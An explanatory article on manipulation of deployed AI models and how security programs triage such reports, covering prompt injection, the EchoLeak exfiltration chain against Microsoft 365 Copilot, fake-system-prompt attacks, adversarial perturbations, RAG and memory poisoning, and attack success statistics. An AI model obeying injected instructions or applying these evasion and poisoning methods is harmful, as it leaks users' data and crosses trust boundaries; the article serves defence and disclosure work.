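# Model manipulation in AI security and what counts as a reportable flaw

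## What it means to manipulate a model, and when that is a security matter

Model manipulation means changing a deployed AI model's behaviour without the right to do so. A deployed model is one that people are already using, for example in a chatbot or a program that sorts their mail. An attacker might type something into the chat window, leave text where the model will later read it, plant material in its training data, or abuse a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a provider's model further on their own data. These techniques have little in common except that the attacker lacks authority. A shop that tells its support bot to talk only about shoes also changes a model's behaviour, but this is not an attack because the shop has the right to do it.

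AI companies take reports of manipulation from outsiders and pay for some of them, so someone has to decide which reports describe a security flaw and which just describe an embarrassing answer. This is harder than for ordinary software. An intruder who has copied a server's password file has clearly broken in, but a strange paragraph from a chatbot could be the result of an attack or normal output. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI*, the paper behind a shared system for reporting AI flaws, that machine-learning models have no clear line between an exploited state and a normal one.

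### The parts of a deployed system

What people call "the model" is usually several parts joined together. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. The system prompt is the developer's standing instruction, which the software places before everything else. Next come the conversation and any retrieved text, meaning documents, web pages or messages that the software fetches to help with the answer. Many assistants also have persistent memory, which is notes about a user that they reread in later sessions, and tools, which are actions the model can request, such as searching the web or sending a message. Changing any of these parts may change the answer to the same question.

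For every reply, the software joins the system prompt, notes, conversation and fetched documents into one string, and the model's weights turn that string into output. If the output calls for a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the string and runs the model again. Nothing in the string reliably separates instructions from material that the model is only supposed to read. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, attributes many security weaknesses in language-model applications to this problem. It compares the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form that expects a name. The equivalent for models is prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as an instruction even though whoever wrote it has no authority to instruct the model.

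Suppose a user named Maria has an assistant that can read and search her inbox, draft replies and send them. Each morning, she asks it what she needs to deal with.

Anyone who has Maria's address can put text in front of the model by sending her a message, without a password or a break-in, so retrieved text is the easiest part for a stranger to reach. An injection is indirect when the instruction arrives this way, in material the model reads on someone else's behalf. A stranger can't normally open Maria's memory notes, but if the assistant saves facts from what it reads, a line from the stranger's email can end up in the notes and come back next month, after Maria has deleted the message.

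Tools can expose an assistant to text written by strangers, such as a calendar invitation or a linked web page. They also determine how much harm manipulation can do. An assistant that can only summarise can mislead its user, but one that can send email can also leak the contents of the user's inbox.

Maria controls the conversation, so an outsider can add text to it mainly by persuading her to paste something. She may also be the attacker, if she tries to talk the assistant out of its restrictions. The developer controls the system prompt, and editing it would normally require a conventional break-in. Overriding it is easier, because the model receives the system prompt and the user's words in the same string.

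Most outsiders cannot change a model's weights directly, but attackers can sometimes affect them through the training data. Developers gather this data from the open web, and NIST describes attackers buying domains that a published dataset still points to and replacing the content there. A developer may also build on a third party's model that already contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. According to NIST, researchers have found backdoors that persist through later fine-tuning and additional safety training.

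In security engineering, a trust boundary separates what one party may control from what belongs to another user, the customer or the provider. The sender of an email may decide what it says, but if its text determines what Maria's assistant does with her files, the sender has crossed that boundary. If Maria coaxes the assistant into swearing at her, she has bypassed one of the developer's restrictions without touching anything that belongs to another user. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. Disputes about jailbreaks are mostly about whether the developer's restrictions are themselves a trust boundary.

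### Three uses of the term

Two of the companies that receive these reports use "model manipulation", or a similar term, more narrowly than the definition above. Google's 2023 criteria for AI bug reports include a category called "Manipulating Models", for attackers who can covertly change a model to trigger pre-defined adversarial behaviours. Its two scenarios are backdoors and tampering with training data. Prompt attacks have a separate category.

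Microsoft's severity table limits model manipulation to attacks during the training phase that tamper with the training data, the training code, the architecture or the settings that govern training. An attack that changes the response to an individual request without changing the model is "inference manipulation". Microsoft classifies editing the stored weights after training as tampering, an older category, rather than as either kind of manipulation.

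So a single outcome, Maria's assistant forwarding invoices to a stranger, gets different names depending on how the stranger brought it about:

| Route | Google's 2023 category | Microsoft's category |
|---|---|---|
| An email carries hidden instructions | Prompt attack | Inference manipulation |
| Poisoned training data plants a backdoor | Manipulating models | Model manipulation |
| An intruder edits the stored weights to add a trigger | Manipulating models | Tampering |

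Persistent memory sits awkwardly in Microsoft's scheme. A planted note outlasts the individual request and yet never touches the weights.

From here on, we use the broad sense, which covers every row, and name Microsoft whenever we mean its narrower one. A person who opens a report sees the behaviour first and often can't tell yet whether an email or a training set produced it, so a term that requires knowing the cause is no help at that stage. The narrow terms become useful later, when the report has to fit a particular company's form.

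### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard, incident

Reporters use these four words interchangeably, but programs mostly distinguish between them. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. They define both a hazard and a vulnerability as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident". The two entries differ only in that safety engineers say "hazard", while security professionals say "vulnerability" when they mean threats to software.

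A flaw, in the same table, is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a policy, explicit or implicit, on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. It is the broadest of the four because it requires neither an attacker nor any harm yet. If Maria's assistant sometimes invents a meeting, that is a flaw. If a stranger's email can make it invent one, the flaw is also a vulnerability in the everyday sense, and if she then travels to Leeds for a meeting that doesn't exist, that is an incident.

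The definition of "flaw" is deliberately broad. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposed a counterpart to coordinated vulnerability disclosure for flaws in machine-learning models. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling the vendor first and the public only after the vendor has had time to act. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that did much to establish the practice, describes vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a *security* policy. Longpre and colleagues define "flaw" in nearly the same words but include violations of other kinds of policy.

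This definition of vulnerability is too loose to help much in judging a report. Even a hazard unrelated to computer security would qualify if a security engineer described it. Security teams apply a stricter test.

### Why bad behaviour may break no security guarantee

Security teams ask about three properties. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to see information can see it. Integrity means that only people entitled to change data, or how a system works, can change them. Availability means that legitimate users can use the system when they need it. Maria's assistant would breach confidentiality by sending her bank statements to a stranger, and integrity by deleting an appointment on his orders. It would breach availability if one malformed message stopped it from opening her inbox.

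Suppose a model tells a user that her flight leaves at eight when the airline's email says six. She may miss the plane, but no outsider has learned anything, altered anything or locked her out. The same is true if she coaxes the model into writing an obscene poem for her own amusement. Both are flaws but not security vulnerabilities, though the first could harm her more than many vulnerabilities would.

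The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) govern entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. They define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Behaviour without a security impact should not count. Examples of impact are more access for an attacker, less availability for the target, or some other breach of security policy. OpenAI's policy on CVE entries (2025) takes the same approach. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (confident false statements) and policy bypasses, and directs people who find them to other channels. NIST covers attacks in general and does count jailbreaks, but to include them it had to add a fourth attacker's goal, "misuse enablement", to availability, integrity and privacy.

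The definitions begin to differ on integrity. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in an email, and Maria's assistant then describes his dubious invoice as already approved. No data has leaked and no record has changed. NIST would call this an integrity violation because the attacker has made the system serve his purpose instead of its intended one. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) would also have counted it, since it classed an injected command as a vulnerability if it substantially changed the model's behaviour, and as a more serious one if other users saw the result. Under the severity table that Microsoft now publishes, a vulnerability must have a specific security impact, such as the theft of another user's data or a privileged action in that user's name, and mere influence over the output is a content issue. The supplier's trick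 could be classed as either, depending on whether the assessor treats the false summary as the whole effect or as the first step towards a payment.

Another dispute is about which part of the system has the vulnerability. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a model under attack is usually doing what it was built to do, turning inputs into outputs, and that the fault lies with the application that exposed it. For any proposed CVE entry, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. In almost all cases, NVIDIA answers no to both. It makes an exception for deliberate poisoning of training data, which can leave a reproducible backdoor in one particular set of weights. An AI working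 group similarly told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in the applications of models.

This is a good argument about which component a CVE entry should cover, but it doesn't justify closing a report. If a stranger's email can make Maria's assistant send her files away, she is just as exposed whether the blame falls on the model's weights or on the software that let the model read her inbox and send messages. The CVE rules also prohibit using the type of technology as the sole basis for deciding whether to assign an entry, so a case can't be accepted or rejected just because it involves AI.

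### Bounty programs and triage

A bug bounty program offers to pay for reports of flaws that meet published rules. A vulnerability disclosure program takes reports without paying. Both have rules on which systems outsiders may test and how, what a report must contain, and where to send it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with American, Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, also recommends "safe harbor" language, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A report that the rules cover is in scope. Content issues, meaning wrong, offensive or forbidden outputs that affect nobody's account, data or permissions, are frequently out of scope for payment, and companies handle them through other channels.

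Triage is the first assessment of whether a report is valid, whether it is in scope and how urgent it is. CISA suggests acknowledging a report within two or three business days and keeping the process separate from customer support, where reports get lost or leak. Staff then assess the risk to the product and its users, without assuming that customers have switched on every recommended protection. CERT/CC separates validating a report from prioritising it, because a team that accepts a report as genuine may still have many others waiting. Some reports are too vague to reproduce, and others describe problems the vendor already knows about.

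Cybersecurity Dive reported from the DEF CON security conference that AI is driving a flood of vulnerability reports, and that CISA is looking at ways to automate parts of triage to spare its limited staff.

### The questions, in order

Someone reviewing a report about Maria's assistant has seven questions to answer. Answering them in order saves work because an early answer often makes the later questions unnecessary.

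1. **What did the attacker change?** An email, a stored note and a set of weights call for different evidence and different repairs.
2. **Who is affected?** If the only person who sees the effect is the person who caused it, most security programs lose interest here.
3. **Does a rule cover it?** The program's published scope decides this, however alarming the screenshot.
4. **Does it repeat?** Model output varies, and one success in an unknown number of tries is weak evidence.
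5. **How serious is it?** Much depends on what the assistant can reach, and on whether Maria has to click anything for the attack to work.
6. **Who must know?** CERT/CC's version is "Who else needs to know what, and when?" The weakness may lie with the company that built the assistant, the provider of the model, or both, and other products may share it.
7. **Is it fixed?** Blocking the one email in the report leaves the sender free to reword it.

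## Recognising manipulation through the model's inputs

An outsider who wants to change a model's behaviour will usually start by manipulating what it reads, without changing its weights. If removing the attacker's text restores normal behaviour, the inputs are the likely cause. Text planted in a document store or an assistant's memory works the same way but lasts longer, which makes it harder to trace.

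### One stream of tokens

Software splits the string that holds the model's instructions and Maria's email into a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The model then computes which token is likely to come next. Developers put markers in the sequence to show where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins. They also train the model on examples in which the system prompt takes priority over the user's instructions, which in turn take priority over text from a web page or a tool. OpenAI calls this ranking the instruction hierarchy.

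Training like this makes the model more likely to follow the right party. A marker is still only one influence on the model's next token, alongside the email's content and wording. An operating system, by contrast, checks a file's permissions every time someone tries to open it, and the result doesn't depend on how cleverly they ask.

Attackers exploit this by writing text that resembles higher-ranking material. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) analyses a public competition to attack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Fake system prompts were among the most common attacks, and variants worked on every model and for every forbidden behaviour in the contest. Some replaced all of the developer's rules, while others only added a single exception. Other entrants announced that a new session had begun, or wrote fake reasoning in which the model appeared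 to have already considered and approved the request.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

NIST's comparison with SQL injection is right about the cause, but databases have a fix, the parameterised query. A web program sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the database parses the command before the visitor's text goes into the slot, so nothing in that text can count as a command.

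Language models have no separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argued in December 2025 that developers who expect one will build unsafe systems. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which publishes his posts under his first name and initial. He says a model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions because it only ever predicts the next token. Developers can train it to favour instructions over data, label the data or scan for attacks, but these methods all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't have. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

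David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that can be tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". He would therefore have designers assume that the trick will sometimes work and limit what it can achieve. If a model can call a tool, designers should plan for the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to that tool.

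The argument is convincing about guarantees, but it doesn't cover how often attacks succeed, and some models now resist hundreds of attempts in some settings. Even if the argument is right, ordinary software can still enforce hard limits around the model, for example by giving an assistant no way to send email, so that nothing it reads can make it send any.

A report that "the model obeyed a sentence in an email" describes a weakness that every current language model shares to some degree. Whether it is a flaw in a particular product depends on what the product let the model access or do in response to that sentence.

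### Direct injection by the user

In direct injection, the user types the overriding text into her own conversation. A clinic's chatbot is a better target for this than Maria's assistant, since nearly everything her assistant can reach already belongs to her. In one contest example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a user gets a medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records through a tool call that its rules forbid.

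The transcript of such a case shows that the reporter wrote the text and ran it in their own session. It is much weaker evidence of what happened next, because a model can invent a convincing patient record or copy of its own system prompt, and a screenshot of invented output looks the same as one of real output. The provider can usually tell whether the output is real from its logs, which may show whether the assistant called the records tool, which patient it asked for and what came back.

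A reporter normally can't see those logs but can make them easy to find by giving the time, the account and any conversation identifier. With the program's permission, she can also set up a second test account and store an unusual made-up phrase in it. If the chatbot then shows that phrase to her first account, it is very unlikely to have invented the phrase.

Some transcripts show only that the model gave a forbidden answer. Getting such an answer is a jailbreak, and whether it counts as a reportable flaw depends on the program's rules.

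### Indirect injection through other people's material

An indirect injection involves two parties, the person who wrote the instruction and the person in whose session the model followed it. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The recruiter sees only an ordinary CV. Web pages, emails, code comments and server logs can carry instructions in the same way.

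The report should establish who could write to the place where the instruction appeared. Suppose a coding assistant obeys a comment in a source file. If only the company's own programmers can edit the file, the finding is minor, since any of them could have changed the program itself. The finding is more serious if a stranger can get a comment into the file by proposing a change, or by publishing a library that the company uses.

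Pasted text is a harder case. If a stranger persuades Maria to copy a paragraph from his website into her chat, it is logged as part of the user's turn, even though he wrote it and she may never have read it closely. The reviewer should therefore check who wrote the text as well as which part of the conversation it appeared in.

A reporter should supply the item in its raw form, such as the email's full source or the page's HTML, because a screenshot will omit any instruction the attacker hid from human readers.

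Reporters often play both attacker and victim, using a separate account for each. This is good practice because it keeps real people's data out of the test. The reviewer only has to check that the accounts had no other connection. If they shared a folder, for example, the "attacker" may have had a right to the supposedly stolen file.

An assistant that repeats an email's hidden instruction in a summary has shown only that it read the instruction, and one that warns Maria about it has resisted the attack. The assistant is more likely to have been manipulated if it does something that the email asked for and Maria didn't, such as sending a message to an address that appears nowhere else in her mailbox. The reporter should also run the same request on the same email with the instruction removed. If the assistant still sends the message, something else caused it.

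### Small changes that make a classifier err

Some input attacks contain no instruction. One example is an adversarial perturbation, a small, calculated change to an input that makes a classifier put it in the wrong category. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail. If the input is a photograph, a person may not see the change.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described the effect in image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also found that an image altered to fool one network would often fool another that had learned from different pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed an explanation a year later, which is easiest to see in a very simple classifier. Suppose it multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and decides by the total. An attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount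 ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift now pushes the total in the same direction, and the total moves by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. If a model simply added up its weighted inputs, an attacker's shifts could be too small to see and still change the total a lot, because they would all push it the same way. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total less than a hundredth as far. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave enough like simple sums for the attack to work.

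Later researchers took the effect beyond digital images. In 2017 Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from most angles. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently published defences and defeated six completely and a seventh in part. In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues used similar calculations to find strings of characters that led chatbots to answer forbidden requests.

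A report of a perturbation needs different evidence from a report of an injection. There may be no second user, because the attacker often submits the input himself, for example by uploading a banned picture to a marketplace. The people at risk are those who rely on the classifier. A single misclassified picture proves little, because classifiers also make mistakes on ordinary pictures. The reporter should send the original and altered pictures, with the category and confidence score each received. The pictures should be the exact files, because a screenshot or recompressed copy can destroy the perturbation. A third version with random changes of the same size is a useful control. If it is also misclassified, the classifier is probably just unreliable on this picture.

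### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group at Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot with a single email. The flaw is known as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

The attack began with an email to an ordinary inbox. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe it as remote and unauthenticated, so the attacker needed no login. The email did have to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to catch indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-prompt injection. It could then sit in the inbox until an employee asked Copilot a question. To answer a question, Copilot searches for relevant material and adds it to the model's input. If the search picked up the attacker's email, its text entered the same sequence of tokens as the company's internal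 documents.

The attack crossed a trust boundary here because the sender's text now controlled what the model did with other people's files. Aim Labs called this an "LLM scope violation". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attacker could extract anything in Copilot's context, meaning anything the software had given the model.

The attacker still had to get the data out of Copilot. In the usual version of this attack, the model writes a link whose web address contains the stolen text, and the data reaches the attacker's server when the user clicks the link. Copilot had a filter that removed suspicious links, and Reddy and Gujral list evading it among the steps of the attack. EchoLeak needed no click because it used an image. A browser requests an image as soon as it displays the page, and that request delivered the data. The term "zero-click" is slightly misleading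 because an employee still had to ask Copilot something, but she only had to use the product normally and didn't have to open the email.

Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability found in an AI system. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison, a software developer who named prompt injection in 2022, identifies three elements that all these attacks combine: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way for data to leave. These elements are a good check on any report of this kind, because if any of them is missing, the attacker can't steal data this way, though he may be able to do other damage.

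Microsoft rated the flaw critical. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* lists its score as 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale, and reports no evidence of malicious exploitation. Information Security Buzz reported that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, about five months after its first report.

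The CVE entry, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces, names Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product and has a dash in place of a version number. It therefore assigns the flaw to the application, as NVIDIA would want. The case was also much clearer than that of the supplier's misleading invoice. An outsider wrote the text, an employee's session ran it and the company's data could leak, so it was hard to call the flaw a content issue.

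### How often attacks succeed

The largest public test took place from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform run by Gray Swan AI, a security company, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the set-up. Entrants attacked agents built on 22 models from eight companies, without knowing which model they faced. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools and set a goal for the attacker in each. An automated judge first ruled on each entry, and experts from the British and American AI safety institutes heard appeals. Prizes totalled $171,800.

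Almost 2,000 contest entrants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or roughly 3.4%, succeeded. The paper's overall success rate is higher, at 12.7%, because it divides successes by sessions, and an entrant could make several attempts in a session. A success rate quoted from this contest is ambiguous unless it is labelled as per attempt or per session.

Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest when the attacker wanted the agent to take a forbidden action with its tools, at 36.8% against 4.2%. For leaks of confidential information, the rates were 29.8% and 7.8%. So the agents were weakest against attacks that let a stranger into someone else's session, and the resulting harm was often of a kind that security teams recognise. Attacks also got every model to commit every type of forbidden behaviour at least once.

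These rates come from motivated people who received immediate feedback and could try again, so they are a better guide to what a persistent attacker could do to the models of early 2025 than to how likely a random malicious email is to work.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. One query was enough to cause violations in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten queries most models came close to 100%. High rates are unsurprising because every attack had already worked at least once. The attacks' success on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini is more informative because neither model had been in the contest. Models from the same provider tended to share weaknesses, and attacks that beat the more robust models usually beat the weaker ones too, so a reviewer who confirms an injection in one product has good reason to test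 related products. More capable models were not consistently safer. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable but differed substantially in how well they resisted attacks.

Developers now publish their own measurements in system cards, which report a model's test results. VentureBeat took figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from the card Anthropic released in February 2026. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, took figures from the June card on Claude Fable 5, which also gives a result for Opus 4.8. In the table, an adaptive attacker is one who revises the attack in response to what the model does.

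| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

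Opus 4.6 appears in the table with both 0% and 78.6%, so a claim that a model "resists prompt injection" is close to meaningless unless the setting is specified. The coding rows don't establish that Anthropic's models got worse between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, because the attacks may have improved. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 are easier to compare because their figures come from the same card, where the newer model did about five times better.

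Repeated attempts clearly help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 17.8% chance per attempt on the graphical interface, an attacker would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In the test, the success rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts. Some targets probably failed within a few attempts while others resisted every attempt, so a reporter who fails twenty times in one scenario has learned little about the next.

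The newest figures for OpenAI are for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, covers prompt injection separately from jailbreaks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Defence against indirect injection was again weaker, as it had been in the competition eighteen months earlier. The 2.87% failure rate matters because an attacker can send many emails. If each message independently had that chance of succeeding, an attacker would have better than even odds of at least one success after 24 messages. The Opus 4.6 results suggest that the real odds would rise more slowly.

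Outside benchmarks allow comparisons between companies, as long as the benchmarks' attacks keep up with the models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. The main evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, a security vendor. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in that claim. But if the claim is right, the model's clean record on other benchmarks partly reflected the attacks they used, and a reviewer shouldn't dismiss a report against Gemini 4 because the model scored well elsewhere.

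## Recognising manipulation through retrieved documents and stored memory

Many assistants answer from text saved earlier in a company wiki, a search index or the assistant's own notes about its user. An attacker who gets a passage into one of these places may not cause a bad answer until weeks later, and the person who receives that answer may never have seen the passage.

### How retrieval works

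A model's training data won't include a returns policy that a shop introduced after the training ended. Developers deal with this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The retrieval source is the place the software searches, such as a document store, a website or a search index.

Suppose a shoe shop builds its support bot this way. The shop's software first cuts the help pages, product manuals and customer reviews into short passages. An encoder (a separate and usually smaller model) turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A customer then asks how long she has to return some boots.

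1. The encoder turns her question into a vector too.
2. The software compares that vector with the vector of each passage. A common method is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results.
3. It picks the few passages with the highest scores, often five.
4. It puts them into the model's input with the question, and the model writes an answer based on them.

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the comparison. If the question is (0.9, 0.1), a passage about returns at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while a size chart at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.18. The score depends on how close the meanings are, regardless of who wrote the passage or whether it is true, so a customer's review can outrank the shop's own policy.

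### Two conditions for a planted passage

A planted passage works only if the software fetches it and the model answers from it, even when a genuine passage disagrees. To be fetched, it must outscore most of the genuine passages for the question the attacker is targeting. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024; published by USENIX Security in 2025) showed that neither condition is enough alone. On one database, the software fetched texts built only to be fetched almost every time, but they produced the attacker's answer for 3% of questions or fewer. Texts built only to steer the model succeeded only as far as the software happened to fetch them. Plain false statements made up about half of the fetched passages and succeeded for 69% of questions, compared with 97% for texts built to meet both conditions. Strings of characters computed to steer the model were never fetched and succeeded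 for 2%.

If the reporter or the provider can list the passages that the software fetched, and the planted passage isn't among them, something else caused the answer.

The main experiments used three public collections of questions, each with its own database. For each of 100 questions per collection, the researchers chose a wrong answer and added five texts supporting it to that database. The software fetched five passages per question. The table shows results for Google's PaLM 2 and an attacker who couldn't see the database or query the encoder.

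| Database | Genuine passages | Correct answers without the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

The attack succeeded between 88% and 99% of the time on all eight models tested, including GPT-4 and several small open ones. A large database gave little protection because a planted text only has to outrank the few passages relevant to one question.

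The set-up favoured the attacker. With five texts planted and five fetched, the model often received only planted text. When the software fetched 50 passages instead, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA dropped to 41%. That is still high, given that only about a tenth of those passages were planted.

Zou and colleagues tried three other defences. Rewording the question before the search lowered the rates in the table to 87%, 93% and 79%. A statistical check for unnatural writing couldn't catch the planted texts without also flagging many genuine ones, because GPT-4 had written the planted texts fluently. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect because no two planted texts were identical.

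The attack is hard to spot for two reasons. The planted texts state false facts and give no orders, so this isn't prompt injection, and a filter that searches for instructions would miss them. The damage is also narrow. When the researchers asked 1,000 other questions from the Natural Questions dataset, the planted texts changed none of the answers. A provider could therefore run its usual accuracy tests, see no change and wrongly dismiss a report of the attack.

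### Who can write to the source

All these results assume that the attacker can add text to the database. The researchers built a chatbot on 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the attack succeeded for 94% to 100% of questions. But they added the attack texts to their own copy, so Wikipedia's editors had no chance to remove them.

Work from 2026 mostly keeps this assumption. *ShieldRAG* (2026), which proposes a defence, gives its attacker access to the document collection and argues that this fits open or weakly governed sources. *DenialRAG* (2026) gives examples of such sources: Wikipedia, indexed web pages, company wikis, shared documentation and material imported from third parties. I would add customer reviews, but not a set of help pages that only three employees can edit. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) assumes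 a weaker and more common attacker, who can only publish a web page. Such a page may still push legitimate evidence out of the retrieved passages. The experiments measure that displacement but not whether a model then repeats the page's claims.

An attacker with write access can't be sure that a passage will stay intact, because real systems process documents before indexing them. *Confundo* (2026) found that even slight rephrasing can halve an attack's effectiveness. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) tested older attacks against software that, like many products, splits documents into chunks and then reranks the results, and found that they performed far worse. Both papers also present attacks that withstand such processing better, so a product that defeats the 2024 methods may still be vulnerable.

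*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) points to benchmarks in which several attackers compete over the same question. A success rate measured with one attacker can be misleading in that setting.

For the shoe shop, the account used to plant the passage matters more than a percentage from a paper. Posting a review from an ordinary customer account shows that any customer could mislead the others, whereas using an administrator's login shows what an insider could do, which is much less surprising. The report should include the passage as submitted, the account's permissions, and the bot's answer with and without the passage. A responsible reporter will also base the test on an invented product, because a false returns policy in a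 live database could mislead real customers.

### Why a planted memory is worse than one bad answer

Persistent memory is like a small retrieval source about one person. Sometimes the model saves a note by calling a tool, and sometimes a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to keep.

Suppose a supplier's email gets Maria's assistant to save a false note that she has already approved all of his invoices. The note can affect the answer to every later question about his invoices, whereas Maria might have checked and caught the mistake if the assistant had said it only once. The assistant also has less reason to doubt the note than a stranger's message, because the note looks like something Maria said herself.

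Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the three steps that such an attack needs. The assistant has to write the note, the software has to fetch it in a later session, and the model has to act on it. The overall chance is

P(written) × P(fetched once written) × P(used once fetched).

For GPT-5.5, false notes about a user's preferences or beliefs had success rates of 99.8%, 92% and 54% at the three steps when the later question was on a related topic, or about 50% overall. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, notes meant to make the assistant take some action had rates of 6.5%, 94% and 60%, or about 4% overall. Almost all of the difference comes from the first step, writing the note to memory, so a defence has most to gain there.

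Whether a note is fetched also depends heavily on the topic of the later question. Software fetched the false preference notes for 90% to 95% of related questions but only 3% to 8% of unrelated ones. A reviewer who plants a note about invoices and then asks about the weather will probably see nothing wrong.

The product around the model can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer false notes when the researchers ran it in a set-up modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark that compares memory systems over several sessions, also found that poisoning success varied substantially between them. A report that names only the model therefore leaves out information the provider needs to reproduce the problem.

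Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of their successful attacks on each of three live assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. Since these attacks had already worked in the laboratory, the counts show that the weakness exists in real products, but they don't measure how common it is. An optimised warning in the system prompt reduced false preference notes to zero on Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, even against attacks adapted to it. On Kimi K2.6 the same defence cut the rate to 6.2%, but adapted attacks raised it to 64.6%.

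### The 2024 report on ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024. In May, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that outsiders could write to it. *ChatGPT*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes tests with a Google document, an uploaded image and a web page. The document and the image both worked, and he could plant dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones. When ChatGPT read the web page, it at first refused to save anything. He later got past this several times, though not reliably, and concluded that the refusal came from the model's behaviour and not from a firm control in the software.

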